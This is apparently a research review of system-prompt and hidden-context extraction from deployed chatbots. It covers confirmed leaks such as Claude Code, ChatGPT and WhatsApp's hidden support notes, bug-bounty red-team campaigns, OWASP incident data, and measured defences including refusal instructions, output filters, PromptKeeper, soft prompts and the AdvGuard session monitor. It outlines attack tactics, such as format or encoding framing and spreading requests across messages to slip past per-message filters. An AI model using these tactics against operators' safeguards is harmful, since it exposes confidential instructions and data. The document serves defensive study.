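Independent copies of the system prompt exist for a few products. xAI publishes Grok's, and the text that Zheng and colleagues extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the published version. The extracted text included the prompt's markup, its principle of maximal truthfulness, and subscription details that a generic description would be unlikely to contain. However, the prompt was already public and could have been in the model's training data. Grok is also an unusual test of secrecy, because it disclosed its instructions without resistance and its developer doesn't keep them secret.

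Claude Code allows a better check of disclosed prompts, because the software package on the user's computer contains the originals. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code for its instructions, it returned 6,973 tokens. Its subagents, helpers that the main agent calls for particular jobs, refused at first but later disclosed their instructions to the main agent. Other people had recovered the prompts by taking the package apart. For the subagent that explores files, the disclosed and recovered prompts had a similarity of 0.94, and both banned it from changing files.

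Zheng and colleagues also argue that their extractions match the structure of system prompts described in published research, and report that 91% include an order of priority. That would leave only four of the 46 texts without one, but their table of ten representative models shows five without one, so the two claims conflict. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the extractions are genuine, because a model can learn what system prompts generally look like.

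Zheng and colleagues then tested five assistants that are in everyday use. For two command-line coding tools, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the real prompt is in the public source code. In describing the test, they do not explain where the reference text for the other three came from. Their agent had 15 attempts at each assistant, and in the table they compare its similarity scores with those of three earlier methods.

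| Assistant | Reference text | *Just Ask* | Raccoon | PLeak | output2prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.856 | 0.573 |
| Codex CLI | Public source code | 0.671 | 0.589 | 0.372 | 0.310 |
| Cursor | Unexplained | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.440 | 0.347 |
| Perplexity Sonar | Unexplained | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Copilot CLI | Unexplained | 0.669 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.445 |
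| Average | | 0.703 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.420 |

Gemini CLI raises the average score from 0.660 for the other four to 0.703. Output2prompt, one of the weaker methods, always writes something that resembles a system prompt, but it scored only 0.310 on Codex CLI, so a score of 0.671 probably reflects real content. However, someone who had never questioned Codex could guess that it is a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands, and that guess might also score well above 0.310. Scoring such guesses would show how much the conversation added.

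### Leaks reported by users

Most public leaks come without an original text to check them against. *Prompt Leaking Risks and Prevention Guide*, published by Akamai, which sells security services, mentions one of the best-known leaks, from Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. The leaked prompt included the chatbot's codename, "Sydney", and its internal rules and capabilities. The codename is useful evidence because a model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary name, but only Microsoft could confirm that it was right. The guide doesn't describe any such confirmation.

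In 2024, a Reddit user greeted ChatGPT and received a long set of instructions in return, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules*. The instructions covered the style of answers in the iPhone app, the use of an image generator and the selection of web pages. The user then got them again by asking directly. OpenAI stopped the greeting from producing the text, but the direct request still worked, and TechRadar's reporter used it to obtain what appeared to be the same information.

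The reporter's result rules out a simple hoax but not a learned answer, since the same model can give two people the same invention. The date in the text is better evidence. The instructions gave the current date as 30 June 2024, and the model could not have learned from its training data which day someone would use it. A model guessing within the right year would have about a 1 in 365 chance of picking the correct date. If the date was correct, an observer who started at even odds should therefore be more than 99% sure that it came from the context window. This makes the surrounding text more credible but doesn't prove every line of it.

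ChatGPT probably also invented some material. Another user got it to describe its "personality", which it called version 2, and compare it with a version 1. It then offered ideas for versions 3 and 4, which TechRadar describes as theoretical. ChatGPT described the personality it claimed to have enabled in much the same style as the speculative ones, so a reader could not have told them apart from the descriptions alone.

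In.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek news article that draws on the Washington Post, reports that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts. By May 2026 he had built a public collection of these prompts, which run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. Even the shortest is far longer than the 1,168-token prompt that Zheng and colleagues used to compare extraction methods.

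Some rules in the collection are too odd to be a model's generic description of itself. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to in.gr, OpenAI apparently added the rule after users noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins, which the company investigated. This outside event explains why such a rule would exist. Other rules, such as Claude's ban on reproducing song lyrics, match the behaviour users see, but a model could also have learned that behaviour in training.

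Corroborating one rule is weak evidence that a text of 27,000 words is complete. An extraction can skip a section without leaving a visible gap, and an outsider has no word count to check it against. Publication also makes later checks harder, because a second extraction from a newer model may not be independent of the first.

### Support chatbots under authorised attack

Companies sometimes pay outsiders to attack their chatbots. These tests should produce better evidence than a user's report because the company has the hidden text and can confirm a leak. Companies usually keep these confirmations confidential.

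*From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, a poster by Akdag at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes an attack on a support chatbot in public use. Akdag carried it out under a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company authorises people to look for flaws. The abstract describes five stages, each exploiting a different weakness in the design. Starting with only a browser and no account, an attacker could obtain the complete system prompt, descriptions of the internal tools and details of the infrastructure. The abstract doesn't name the company or report that it confirmed the text, so the claim that the prompt was complete is Akdag's own judgement. It also doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

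In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab involving more than 200 attempts against a customer's pre-production support assistant. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, and all failed. El Yadini then switched to specifying the form its answers should take, and attempt 131 was the first to return anything.

Success came from a change of approach. Persistence alone would probably not have worked, because after 129 failures, requests of the first kind were clearly very unlikely to succeed.

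The assistant leaked the names of its component agents, its tools and the data it sent to them, retrieved documents, internal procedures for support staff, and the output of a safety classifier. It never leaked its system prompt. In the pharmacy's case, a customer might get none of the 400-word prompt and still read the notes for staff. A study that measured only how much of the system prompt was recovered would have counted this campaign as a complete failure.

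El Yadini repeated the promising requests in fresh sessions until they worked reliably, which makes it unlikely that the chatbot made up the text by chance. To protect the customer, he published the results from a simplified copy of the system, built around a fictional health insurer, so readers have to rely on his account of the original documents. He notes that the copy shows how the leak works but not how often it succeeded on the real system.

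### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes the best-documented leak of October 2026, which did not involve a conversation with a chatbot. Saltman's company, Redact, found instructions for an AI system in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages. The text did not appear on screen, but anyone could read it in the page's source. After the first discovery on 8 October, Redact checked all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

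Most of the blocks were harmless, but two restricted what the chatbot could tell people about their legal position. A note on the account deletion page, covering users who had lost their phone or number, gave the waiting periods for automatic deletion and forbade the chatbot to recommend a data protection authority or other regulator. A note on the reporting and blocking page applied whenever a user mentioned lawyers or legal action. It forbade any reference to privacy laws, even if the user had raised them first, and advised that users consult a qualified legal professional. WhatsApp's European privacy policy, by contrast, says users have the right to complain to a regulator.

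WhatsApp's response leaves little doubt that the text was genuine. According to Saltman, the company told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, since fixed. The notes he quotes were still there on the evening of 15 October, but all 102 blocks were gone by the early hours of 18 October. The hidden text is in the Internet Archive's 9 October copy of the account-deletion page but not in its 18 October copy. РБК-Україна's *Скандальний злив коду*, a Ukrainian news report, says journalists checked the archived code themselves and confirmed the instructions. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on the word of Redact, which sells privacy software and gains from the publicity.

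The effect of the instructions is less clear. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* notes that the investigation documents rules prepared for the assistant, not actual conversations. The chatbot may have ignored some of them. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that WhatsApp did not tell WIRED how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read it.

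Repeated questions would have been a poor way to discover these rules, because the only sign of a rule against mentioning something is that the chatbot doesn't mention it. Suppose that without the rule the chatbot would mention a regulator in 20% of its answers about deletion. A user would then need 14 answers in a row without a mention before the probability of this happening by chance fell below 5%. Even then, the user would not know whether an instruction or the model's training was responsible. The page code immediately showed that there was an instruction and gave its exact wording.

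### What incident records count

No one knows how often users extract hidden context from deployed chatbots. The security body OWASP used incident records for the first time in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These data account for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners accounts for the rest.

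The OWASP list ranks "Hidden Context Exposure" eighth. In 2025 the category ranked seventh and was called "System Prompt Leakage". The new name reflects its broader scope, which covers all hidden context. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse, with severity ranging from informative to critical. For instance, a leaked tool description can help an attacker misuse the tool.

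The drop of one place, to eighth, doesn't show that leaks have become rarer. Misinformation and excessive consumption of computing resources both rose past the category, while unsafe handling of model output fell below it. The ranking is also based more on judgements about severity than on incident data, so it can't be used to work out how often leaks happen.

Classification could also hide part of the problem. If a chatbot discloses a password from its system prompt, the incident also fits "Sensitive Information Disclosure", which is second on the list. An SC Media article produced with OWASP describes another category that covers weaknesses in retrieval and agent memory, including ways to infer the contents of other customers' documents. An incident in which someone copies the pharmacy's retrieval store might therefore be recorded under any of three headings.

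Many extractions never reach a public database. The chatbot can keep working normally after a successful extraction, so the operator sees only another conversation in its logs. If the user reconstructs the instructions from ordinary answers, even a careful reviewer may find nothing suspicious. By contrast, a customer who receives false information from a chatbot may suffer a loss and complain.

The number of cases in a public database does not show how often users extract hidden context. Suppose users do so 1,000 times in a year, operators or researchers notice 5% of these cases, and they report a fifth of those. The database then receives ten reports. If 86% of them contain enough detail to classify, as in OWASP's collection, about nine cases remain. The database would also contain nine cases if only nine extractions had occurred and all had been noticed, reported and classified.

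The reported leaks show other ways cases can go uncounted. The ChatGPT user posted on Reddit, and Johnson put his prompts in a public collection. Akdag and El Yadini worked under agreements with companies they do not name. None of this necessarily leads to an entry in a vulnerability database, and a collection of prompts from many chatbots might produce one entry or none.

Low incident counts may also mean that defences are working. Prompt injection came first in the practitioners' vote, but the incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. According to Invicti, OWASP's explanation is that companies know this risk well and defend against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. The same could be true of some hidden-context leaks, but we can't tell from the number of recorded incidents whether defences stopped the attacks or nobody noticed them.

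## Tests of defences in the prompt, the model and the output

Controlled tests can show whether a defence works, unlike incident counts, because researchers can run the same attack with and without it. The simplest defences act on a single request or answer. An operator can reword the system prompt, screen the user's message, rely on the model's training, filter the answer, or store the instructions in a form that people can't read.

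### Instructions to refuse

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. Many developers already use one. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms with hostile requests, and counted 1,064 (89%) as leaking. The researchers asked developers to confirm the leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the answers were consistent in at least seven of ten repetitions and two reviewers agreed.

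About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure. Such instructions may have been more common among the applications that didn't leak, but there were only 136 of those. Even if all 136 had an instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven defences against their two-message attack. Five change the system prompt by adding two worked examples, adding an instruction to refuse, putting the developer's instructions and the user's question in separate turns, placing instructions on both sides of the question, or marking each part with tags. The sixth makes the model answer in a fixed data format. The seventh has GPT-3.5 rewrite each message before it reaches the chatbot. The table shows the attack success rate with each defence.

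| Defence | Commercial, opening | Commercial, follow-up | Open, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 82.2% | 92.7% |
| Worked examples | 18.7% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Instruction to refuse | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.3% |
| Separate turns | 11.9% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Instructions on both sides | 7.6% | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Tags | 22.6% | 85.6% | 97.5% |
| Fixed data format | 4.1% | 67.8% | 64.5% |
| Rewritten messages | 0.3% | 49.8% | 84.8% |
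| All seven | 0.0% | 5.3% | 59.8% |

Rewriting messages with GPT-3.5 almost eliminated leaks at the opening message because that message combined an ordinary question with the request for hidden text. GPT-3.5 was instructed to produce a question about the chatbot's subject, so it kept the ordinary question and dropped the request. The follow-up contained only the challenge and the request, and GPT-3.5 often reworded the request as a clear question. An attacker can leave out the ordinary question, so the follow-up result better indicates how much protection rewriting gives.

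The instruction to refuse helped most at the follow-up, but its effect varied widely between models. The attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.5% on GPT-4 and from 84.6% to 0.5% on GPT-3.5, but only from 43.2% to 41.0% on Gemini Pro and from 97.5% to 90.0% on Cohere's Command R. Averaging the results for individual models gives about 40%, not the published 32%. The instruction did not help on the open models.

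With all seven defences in place, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 no longer leaked at the follow-up, while Gemini Pro and Cohere's two models still leaked in 9% to 10% of cases. The published figure for open models, 59.8%, matches the average of Mixtral and Llama 2 alone. Including Mistral lowers the average to 56.0%.

The instruction adds 43 tokens to each request. Rewriting adds 58 tokens and a delay, because a second model has to process the message first. Agarwal and colleagues report the overhead in tokens, but an operator would also want to know how often the rewriter distorts a genuine question.

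In tests described in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), placing the system prompt after the user's text worked best against very long hostile messages. However, with this placement, the model Gemma 3 27B often leaked the system prompt by repeating it at the start of its answer.

### Why another test found a much smaller effect

Zheng and colleagues tested two instructions on models from late 2025. The plain one told the model not to reveal its prompt. The detailed one described the attacker's strategies, how to recognise them and how to respond. The table gives the semantic similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt.

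| Model | No instruction | Plain | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered similarity by 6.0% on average and the detailed one by 18.4%. Claude's score rose by 0.016 with the plain instruction, but a change that small could easily be chance.

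Part of the disagreement with Agarwal and colleagues arises because the studies use different measures. Suppose an instruction makes the pharmacy's chatbot summarise its prompt instead of reciting it. ROUGE-L recall might fall from 1.0 to 0.3. Agarwal and colleagues would record this as a complete success for the defence because it is below the 0.9 threshold. Semantic similarity might fall only from 1.0 to 0.85, which Zheng and colleagues would record as a 15% reduction.

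The percentages are also calculated as if a similarity of zero meant no leakage, although unrelated system prompts can score far higher. If unrelated prompts scored 0.5 here, the plain instruction would have removed about 20% of the similarity above that level and the detailed one about 60%. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure this baseline, so a remaining score above 0.5 doesn't prove that much text still leaked.

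The measures can't explain everything, because in Agarwal and colleagues' test the same instruction had very different effects on different models. Jiang and colleagues added an instruction against disclosure to prompts from the GPT Store and sent 16 types of hostile request to Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity fell only from 91.0 to 90.0 on their scale of −100 to 100. BLEU, which measures shared phrases and should drop sharply if a model stops reciting its prompt, rose from 31.0 to 31.9. This small model didn't obey the instruction, much like the open models of 2024.

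The attackers also differed. Agarwal and colleagues sent two fixed messages, while Zheng and colleagues' agent could try something else after a refusal. But the detailed instruction that Zheng and colleagues tested had an unusual advantage, because it described the strategies of the agent used in the attack. A developer would have to write such an instruction without knowing which strategies an attacker will use.

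*PSM* replaces handwritten protective instructions with ones found by automated search. A language model proposes wordings, and the search looks for those that reduce leakage while keeping the chatbot's answers useful. The developer only needs to send requests to the target model, so the method also works with commercial models.

### Training models to rank instructions

An instruction to refuse can work only if the model gives it priority over the user's request. Developers encourage this by training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above text from tools. The training includes conflicts between these levels and rewards answers that follow the higher one. Zheng and colleagues trace the scheme to 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues.

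The hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions, so it offers little protection if the system prompt doesn't mention secrecy. If a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot to describe its instructions and nothing forbids this, a helpful answer violates no higher-ranked instruction. Ordinary questions can also reveal part of the prompt without causing a conflict. When the chatbot follows its prompt and passes a £60 refund request to staff, the customer learns something about the refund limit.

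Giving retrieved passages the lowest priority should stop the model from obeying an instruction hidden in a supplier's leaflet. It doesn't keep the passages secret, because the model can still quote the leaflet to a customer.

The strongest evidence that training matters comes from *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, which gave every model the same instruction to protect a random code. The code leaked from 296 models but not from another 50. The instruction can't explain that difference, but the models' training and the providers' filters may each account for some of it.

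Agarwal and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to recognise extraction requests, using more than 1,300 examples, each with a polite refusal. The training cost less than $200 but didn't help. The attack's success rate at the follow-up message was 95.5% before training and 97.2% afterwards. They suggest that the training set was too small, or that their attack looked too harmless for the model to recognise.

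With all seven other defences in place, the same model leaked in only 0.2% of cases without the extra training and 0.1% with it. It could evidently follow protective instructions when it had them.

### Screening requests

A filter can also stop a suspicious message before it reaches the chatbot. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 look for hostile requests and revise them. Against attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, this only reduced the similarity between the extracted text and the hidden text from 91.0 to 89.3. In one case, the filter removed an order to ignore earlier instructions but kept the request to process the hidden text, and that request caused the leak.

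Filters designed for prompt injection tend to look for injected instructions, which extraction doesn't need. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks* reports that DataSentinel, an injection detector, detected 38.3% of the extraction requests in the paper's collection.

*Proxy Barrier* describes a different kind of screen, in which a second language model receives the user's message first and is told only to repeat it. If the second model does anything else, the application assumes that the message contains an attempt to override instructions and blocks it. The operator doesn't need access to the chatbot's internals or even its system prompt. The best reported effectiveness is 98.8%. A polite question about the chatbot's rules might still pass, because the second model can easily repeat it.

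### Filters for copied text

An output filter has an advantage over a request filter, because it can compare the answer with the real prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that blocks any answer containing five consecutive words from the system prompt. They concluded that it wasn't enough to prevent extraction.

If the chatbot recites the pharmacy's rule "Refer any refund request above forty pounds to the duty pharmacist first", the filter finds eight matching five-word sequences. A reworded answer that keeps only "forty pounds" passes, but the customer still learns the limit. A French translation also passes because it has no matching sequences. The chatbot could also disclose the rule over three answers, with four words in each, and all three would pass.

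If the pharmacy used a stricter filter that blocked every answer sharing two consecutive words with its prompt, it would also block ordinary answers that mention the duty pharmacist. Changing the format of the disclosed text also defeats some safeguards. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) notes that models protected against direct requests may still disclose instructions when a user frames the request as a formatting or encoding task.

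Comparing meanings instead of words should catch paraphrases, but its accuracy depends on the encoder. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that replaced answers too similar in meaning to the prompt. Their encoder was trained mainly on English text, so the filter could miss a French translation of an English prompt. Nayan and colleagues define leakage as reconstruction in exact or equivalent words, over one answer or several. Even a perfect comparison of meanings would catch only disclosures contained in a single answer.

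### PromptKeeper

Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to test whether an answer shows signs of having depended on the prompt at all, rather than to judge how similar the two are.

For each answer *r* to a query *q*, the application calculates how predictable the answer's words were, given the hidden prompt *p*:

$$M(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid p, q, r_{1:t-1})$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. The model computes these probabilities anyway as it writes. *M* is high when the chatbot recites its refund rule, for example, because the prompt makes each next word easy to predict.

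Before launch, the operator collects two sets of answers. One comes from real users' questions answered with the prompt. The other comes from the model without the prompt, using questions that have nothing to do with it. The operator works out how *M* is distributed in each set. When a new answer arrives, PromptKeeper compares how well its value fits the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M(r))}{g_{\text{without}}(M(r))}$$

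A low ratio means that the answer looks like one written without the prompt, and the application sends it unchanged. A ratio above a cut-off counts as leakage. The operator sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share α of answers that depend on the prompt pass as safe. Jiang and colleagues use α = 0.05.

When PromptKeeper detects leakage, it discards the answer and has the model write a new one using a dummy prompt instead of the real one. The dummy prompt has the same language and length as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. To make the dummy prompt, Jiang and colleagues ask the model to write a generic system prompt and then adjust its length by hand.

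Refusing would be simpler than using a dummy prompt, but a refusal can reveal which of the user's statements matched the hidden prompt. In Jiang and colleagues' test with a hidden word limit, the refusals revealed the limit. With a dummy prompt, the model stated every limit the attacker asked for, including those near the real one, so the attacker could no longer tell right guesses from wrong ones by its answers.

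Writing a second answer takes time, and a noticeable delay could give the user the same information as a refusal. Jiang and colleagues describe a version for answers that appear word by word. It checks the text as the model writes it and switches to the dummy prompt partway through, without starting again.

The table compares PromptKeeper with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using 79 prompts from the GPT Store. The scores are semantic similarities, and the last row gives the floor.

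| Defence | Hostile questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Request filter | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Instruction to refuse | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Similarity filter | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

For hostile questions, PromptKeeper reduced the similarity between the reconstructed and hidden prompts to the floor. For ordinary questions, it removed about three quarters of the similarity above the floor, except with Mistral 7B, where it removed about 60%. No other defence in the test had much effect on reconstruction from answers to ordinary questions.

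However, an operator wants most answers to depend on the prompt. The pharmacy, for example, wrote its refund rule so that the chatbot would follow it. Taken literally, α = 0.05 would replace about 95% of answers like those in the first calibration set, which come from real questions and the real prompt. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report a good balance between secrecy and following the prompt, as rated by GPT-4. A higher α made the chatbot follow the prompt better but slightly reduced protection.

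*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks* reports a much worse balance between leakage and usefulness for PromptKeeper. A language model graded both from 1 to 10 on 50 public prompts. PromptKeeper scored 4.0 to 5.6 for usefulness on three models, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for four defences that only change the prompt's wording. The researchers attribute this to false alarms, which occur because real answers vary more than PromptKeeper assumes. On Llama 3.1 8B, its leakage score was still 5.9, within the wording defences' range of 5.6 to 7.1. The two studies used different attacks, prompts and measures, so it's unclear why PromptKeeper reduced leakage to the minimum on this model in one and barely helped in the other.

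PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide. It assumes that the prompt stays the same, so a chatbot that retrieves new passages for each question would need new distributions each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest preparing the distributions in advance when an application switches between a few fixed prompts, but that doesn't help with a store of 2,000 passages.

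### Prompts without readable text

A model can't recite its instructions if the context window doesn't contain them in readable form. A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. PromptObfuscation replaces those vectors with a different set, called a "soft prompt". It adjusts the new vectors until the model's answers to sample questions resemble those it gives with the original prompt. The new vectors needn't correspond to any words.

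*You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025) argues that teaching models to refuse known attacks leaves them open to new ones, and presents a simple attack that extracted prompts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its proposed defence, SysVec, removes the system prompt from the context window and instead adds a vector to the model's calculations at an intermediate layer.

In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) replace the original prompt with a proxy that serves the same function but whose meaning is obscured. An attacker may still extract something, but it should be of little use for copying the chatbot. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the method protected the prompt in 94.7% of 264 test configurations and did significantly better than filters and instructions.

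The comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks* includes the other two methods, PromptObfuscation and SysVec. On Llama 3.1 8B, both had a leakage score of 1.1, practically the lowest possible. But usefulness fell to 5.3 with PromptObfuscation and 4.4 with SysVec, compared with more than 7 for the wording defences. The researchers attribute this to the sample questions, which can't cover every instruction in a complex prompt. In a separate test with agents, PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent that mainly had to keep up a persona, but not of one with many detailed rules. The pharmacy's chatbot, with its refund limit and its rule about shortages, is more like the second agent.

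Even with these methods, a customer could still find the refund limit by asking about different amounts, because a perfect replacement would make the chatbot behave exactly as before. The comparison used hostile requests, so its leakage scores don't show how well the methods stop someone from reconstructing hidden information from ordinary answers.

All three methods also need more control over the model than a developer normally has with a commercial service. The operator has to insert vectors into a running model and repeat the optimisation for each new prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the optimisation took about 39 minutes with PromptObfuscation and 30 with SysVec on one high-end processor.

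### Making the model attend to the instruction

The same researchers also examined why readable instructions fail. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the next one. Each weight comes from a score *ℓ* for how well the earlier token matches what the model is about to write:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

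Because the scores are exponents, a moderate difference between them becomes a large difference in weight. A token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times as much attention.

The researchers tested three small models on every combination of ten system prompts, 100 protective instructions and 200 hostile requests, a total of 200,000 cases per model. In successful attacks, the models gave more attention to the request and less to the protective instruction, starting with the first word of the answer, which the researchers call attention drift. They argue that the request matches the coming answer slightly better than the instruction does, and that the exponential in the attention calculation turns this small difference into a large advantage.

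Their averages explain only part of it. For Llama 2, slightly more of the request's tokens had positive scores (1.54% against 1.39%), and the average positive score was higher (0.34 against 0.24). Together, these differences would give the request only about 20% more attention. A larger drift would need a few tokens with much higher scores, which can't be seen in an average.

Their defence, AREA, keeps the original prompt and adds a soft prompt after the protective instruction. A computer chooses its vectors *s* to minimise

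$$\lambda_t L_t(s) + \lambda_b L_b(s) + \lambda_u L_u(s)$$

The first term is lower when the model attends more to the instruction than to the user's message. The second rewards a fixed refusal to hostile requests. The third penalises changes to ordinary answers. The λ values set the weight of each term.

On Llama 3.1 8B, AREA scored 1.4 for leakage and 7.1 for usefulness, so it came close to the replacement methods on secrecy and to the wording defences on usefulness. The optimisation took about nine minutes. These scores don't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because AREA also trains the refusal directly, which alone might produce much of the improvement.

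The researchers also let a language model revise its attacks using the chatbot's answers, and leakage rose slightly over the rounds. They then selected the best attacks by their similarity to the real prompt, an advantage that no real user has. After 90 rounds, similarity reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases and general descriptions. Changing the weight on ordinary answers restored some of the protection, so an operator may have to choose between AREA's usefulness and its resistance to a persistent attacker.

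## Tests of defences across a session and around the data

A filter that judges each message separately can miss an attack spread over many messages. For example, the questions that revealed the pharmacy's insulin shortage each looked harmless on their own.

Filters that give each message a risk score have the same problem. If the pharmacy blocks messages that score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, someone who sends 40 messages that each score 0.3 never triggers the filter. A session monitor analyses a user's queries together, so it can also detect that one customer has asked for nearly the same thing 40 times.

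### How AdvGuard links a user's messages

Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a session monitor that looks for this kind of repetition. It reads the user's messages before the chatbot does, together with a label for the session. It doesn't need the system prompt, the chatbot's answers or access to the model's internals.

AdvGuard first scores the risk of each message separately, using a small language model trained on extraction requests. It blocks any message that scores above 0.8.

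AdvGuard adds each message that passes this filter to a graph as a point. It uses an encoder to turn the message into a vector, finds the most similar earlier message in the session, and links the two if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers measured how similar each of 10,000 varied harmless queries was to its second-closest neighbour. They chose the value that 80% of these similarities fell below.

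Linked messages form groups. AdvGuard gives each group *C* a score by adding up the similarities $w_{ij}$ on its links:

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}$$

Each message links to at most one earlier message, so a group of *n* messages has *n* − 1 links. If someone sends the pharmacy's chatbot 30 linked requests for its instructions, with an average similarity of 0.8, the group scores 29 × 0.8 = 23.2. Four linked questions about a late parcel, with an average similarity of 0.6, score 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

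The next step is Grubbs' test, a standard statistical test for outliers. It measures how far the largest score lies above the mean of all the groups' scores, in standard deviations:

$$G = \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{sd}(s)}$$

If a session contains ten groups, nine that score 1 and one that scores 23.2, then *G* is 2.85. At the 1% significance level that AdvGuard uses, the cut-off for ten groups is about 2.41, so the high-scoring group counts as an outlier.

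Grubbs' test can miss large groups when there are several, because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. With two groups at 23.2 and eight at 1, *G* is only 1.90, and neither large group counts as an outlier. The test also needs at least three groups, and Nayan and colleagues don't say what AdvGuard does when a session consists of a single long series of extraction attempts.

A high score doesn't prove an attack, because a customer who has the chatbot revise the same letter of complaint 30 times also produces a large group. AdvGuard therefore passes outliers to a classifier that uses the group's shape. Thirty messages form a chain if each one after the first is most similar to the message just before it, and a star if the last 29 are all most similar to the first. Both shapes score 23.2 when the average similarity is 0.8.

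To capture the difference, AdvGuard builds a second graph in which each link of the first becomes a point, and it joins two points if their links share a message. In this second graph, the chain has 28 connections between its 29 points, while the star has 406. A graph convolutional network, a neural network that takes graphs as input, then labels the group as harmless or as an attack. The points' initial values are the similarities, and each of the network's three layers combines every point's value with those of its neighbours. The network doesn't receive the messages' words, so it has to distinguish an extraction attempt from a much-revised letter using only the similarities and the graph's shape.

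AdvGuard applies the outlier test and the classifier only to groups of at least 30 messages, and repeats the check every ten messages. If the classifier finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

### How many attack messages AdvGuard detected

Nayan and colleagues added messages from four existing attacks to five collections of harmless queries, with one attack message for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack messages (its recall), depending on the attack and the collection. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages, and less than 1% in most tests. The table compares its recall with that of two detectors that judge each message separately.

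| Source of attack messages | PromptGuard | LLMGuard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito | 95–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
| PromptFuzz | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| PLeak | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |
| LeakAgent | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |

AdvGuard's advantage is small for the first two attacks and large for PLeak and LeakAgent, which write their requests automatically. Some of the advantage probably comes from training. The researchers trained AdvGuard's message filter on extraction requests, but ran the other two detectors as released, and those detectors have to recognise a much wider range of attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much AdvGuard gains from linking messages.

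A separate test measured what each part of AdvGuard contributes. On three collections of real or realistic conversations, the message filter alone detected 69% of attack messages. Adding the graph and the outlier test raised this to 100%. Adding the classifier reduced false alarms, from 6.7% to 3.2% in the most varied collection.

In another test, the researchers trained the classifier on three of the attacks and tried it on the fourth. It detected 99.98% on average, with no false alarms. The classifier can therefore detect an attack it was not trained on, at least when that attack also sends many variations on a theme.

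Some of the published summary scores are too favourable. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For one test, the paper gives a recall of 99.95%, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% and an F1 score of 98%. With the paper's stated mix of nine harmless messages for every attack message, almost a quarter of the alarms would be false and F1 would be about 87%. A later test with the same false-alarm rate has a published F1 of 86%, which is consistent with that mix.

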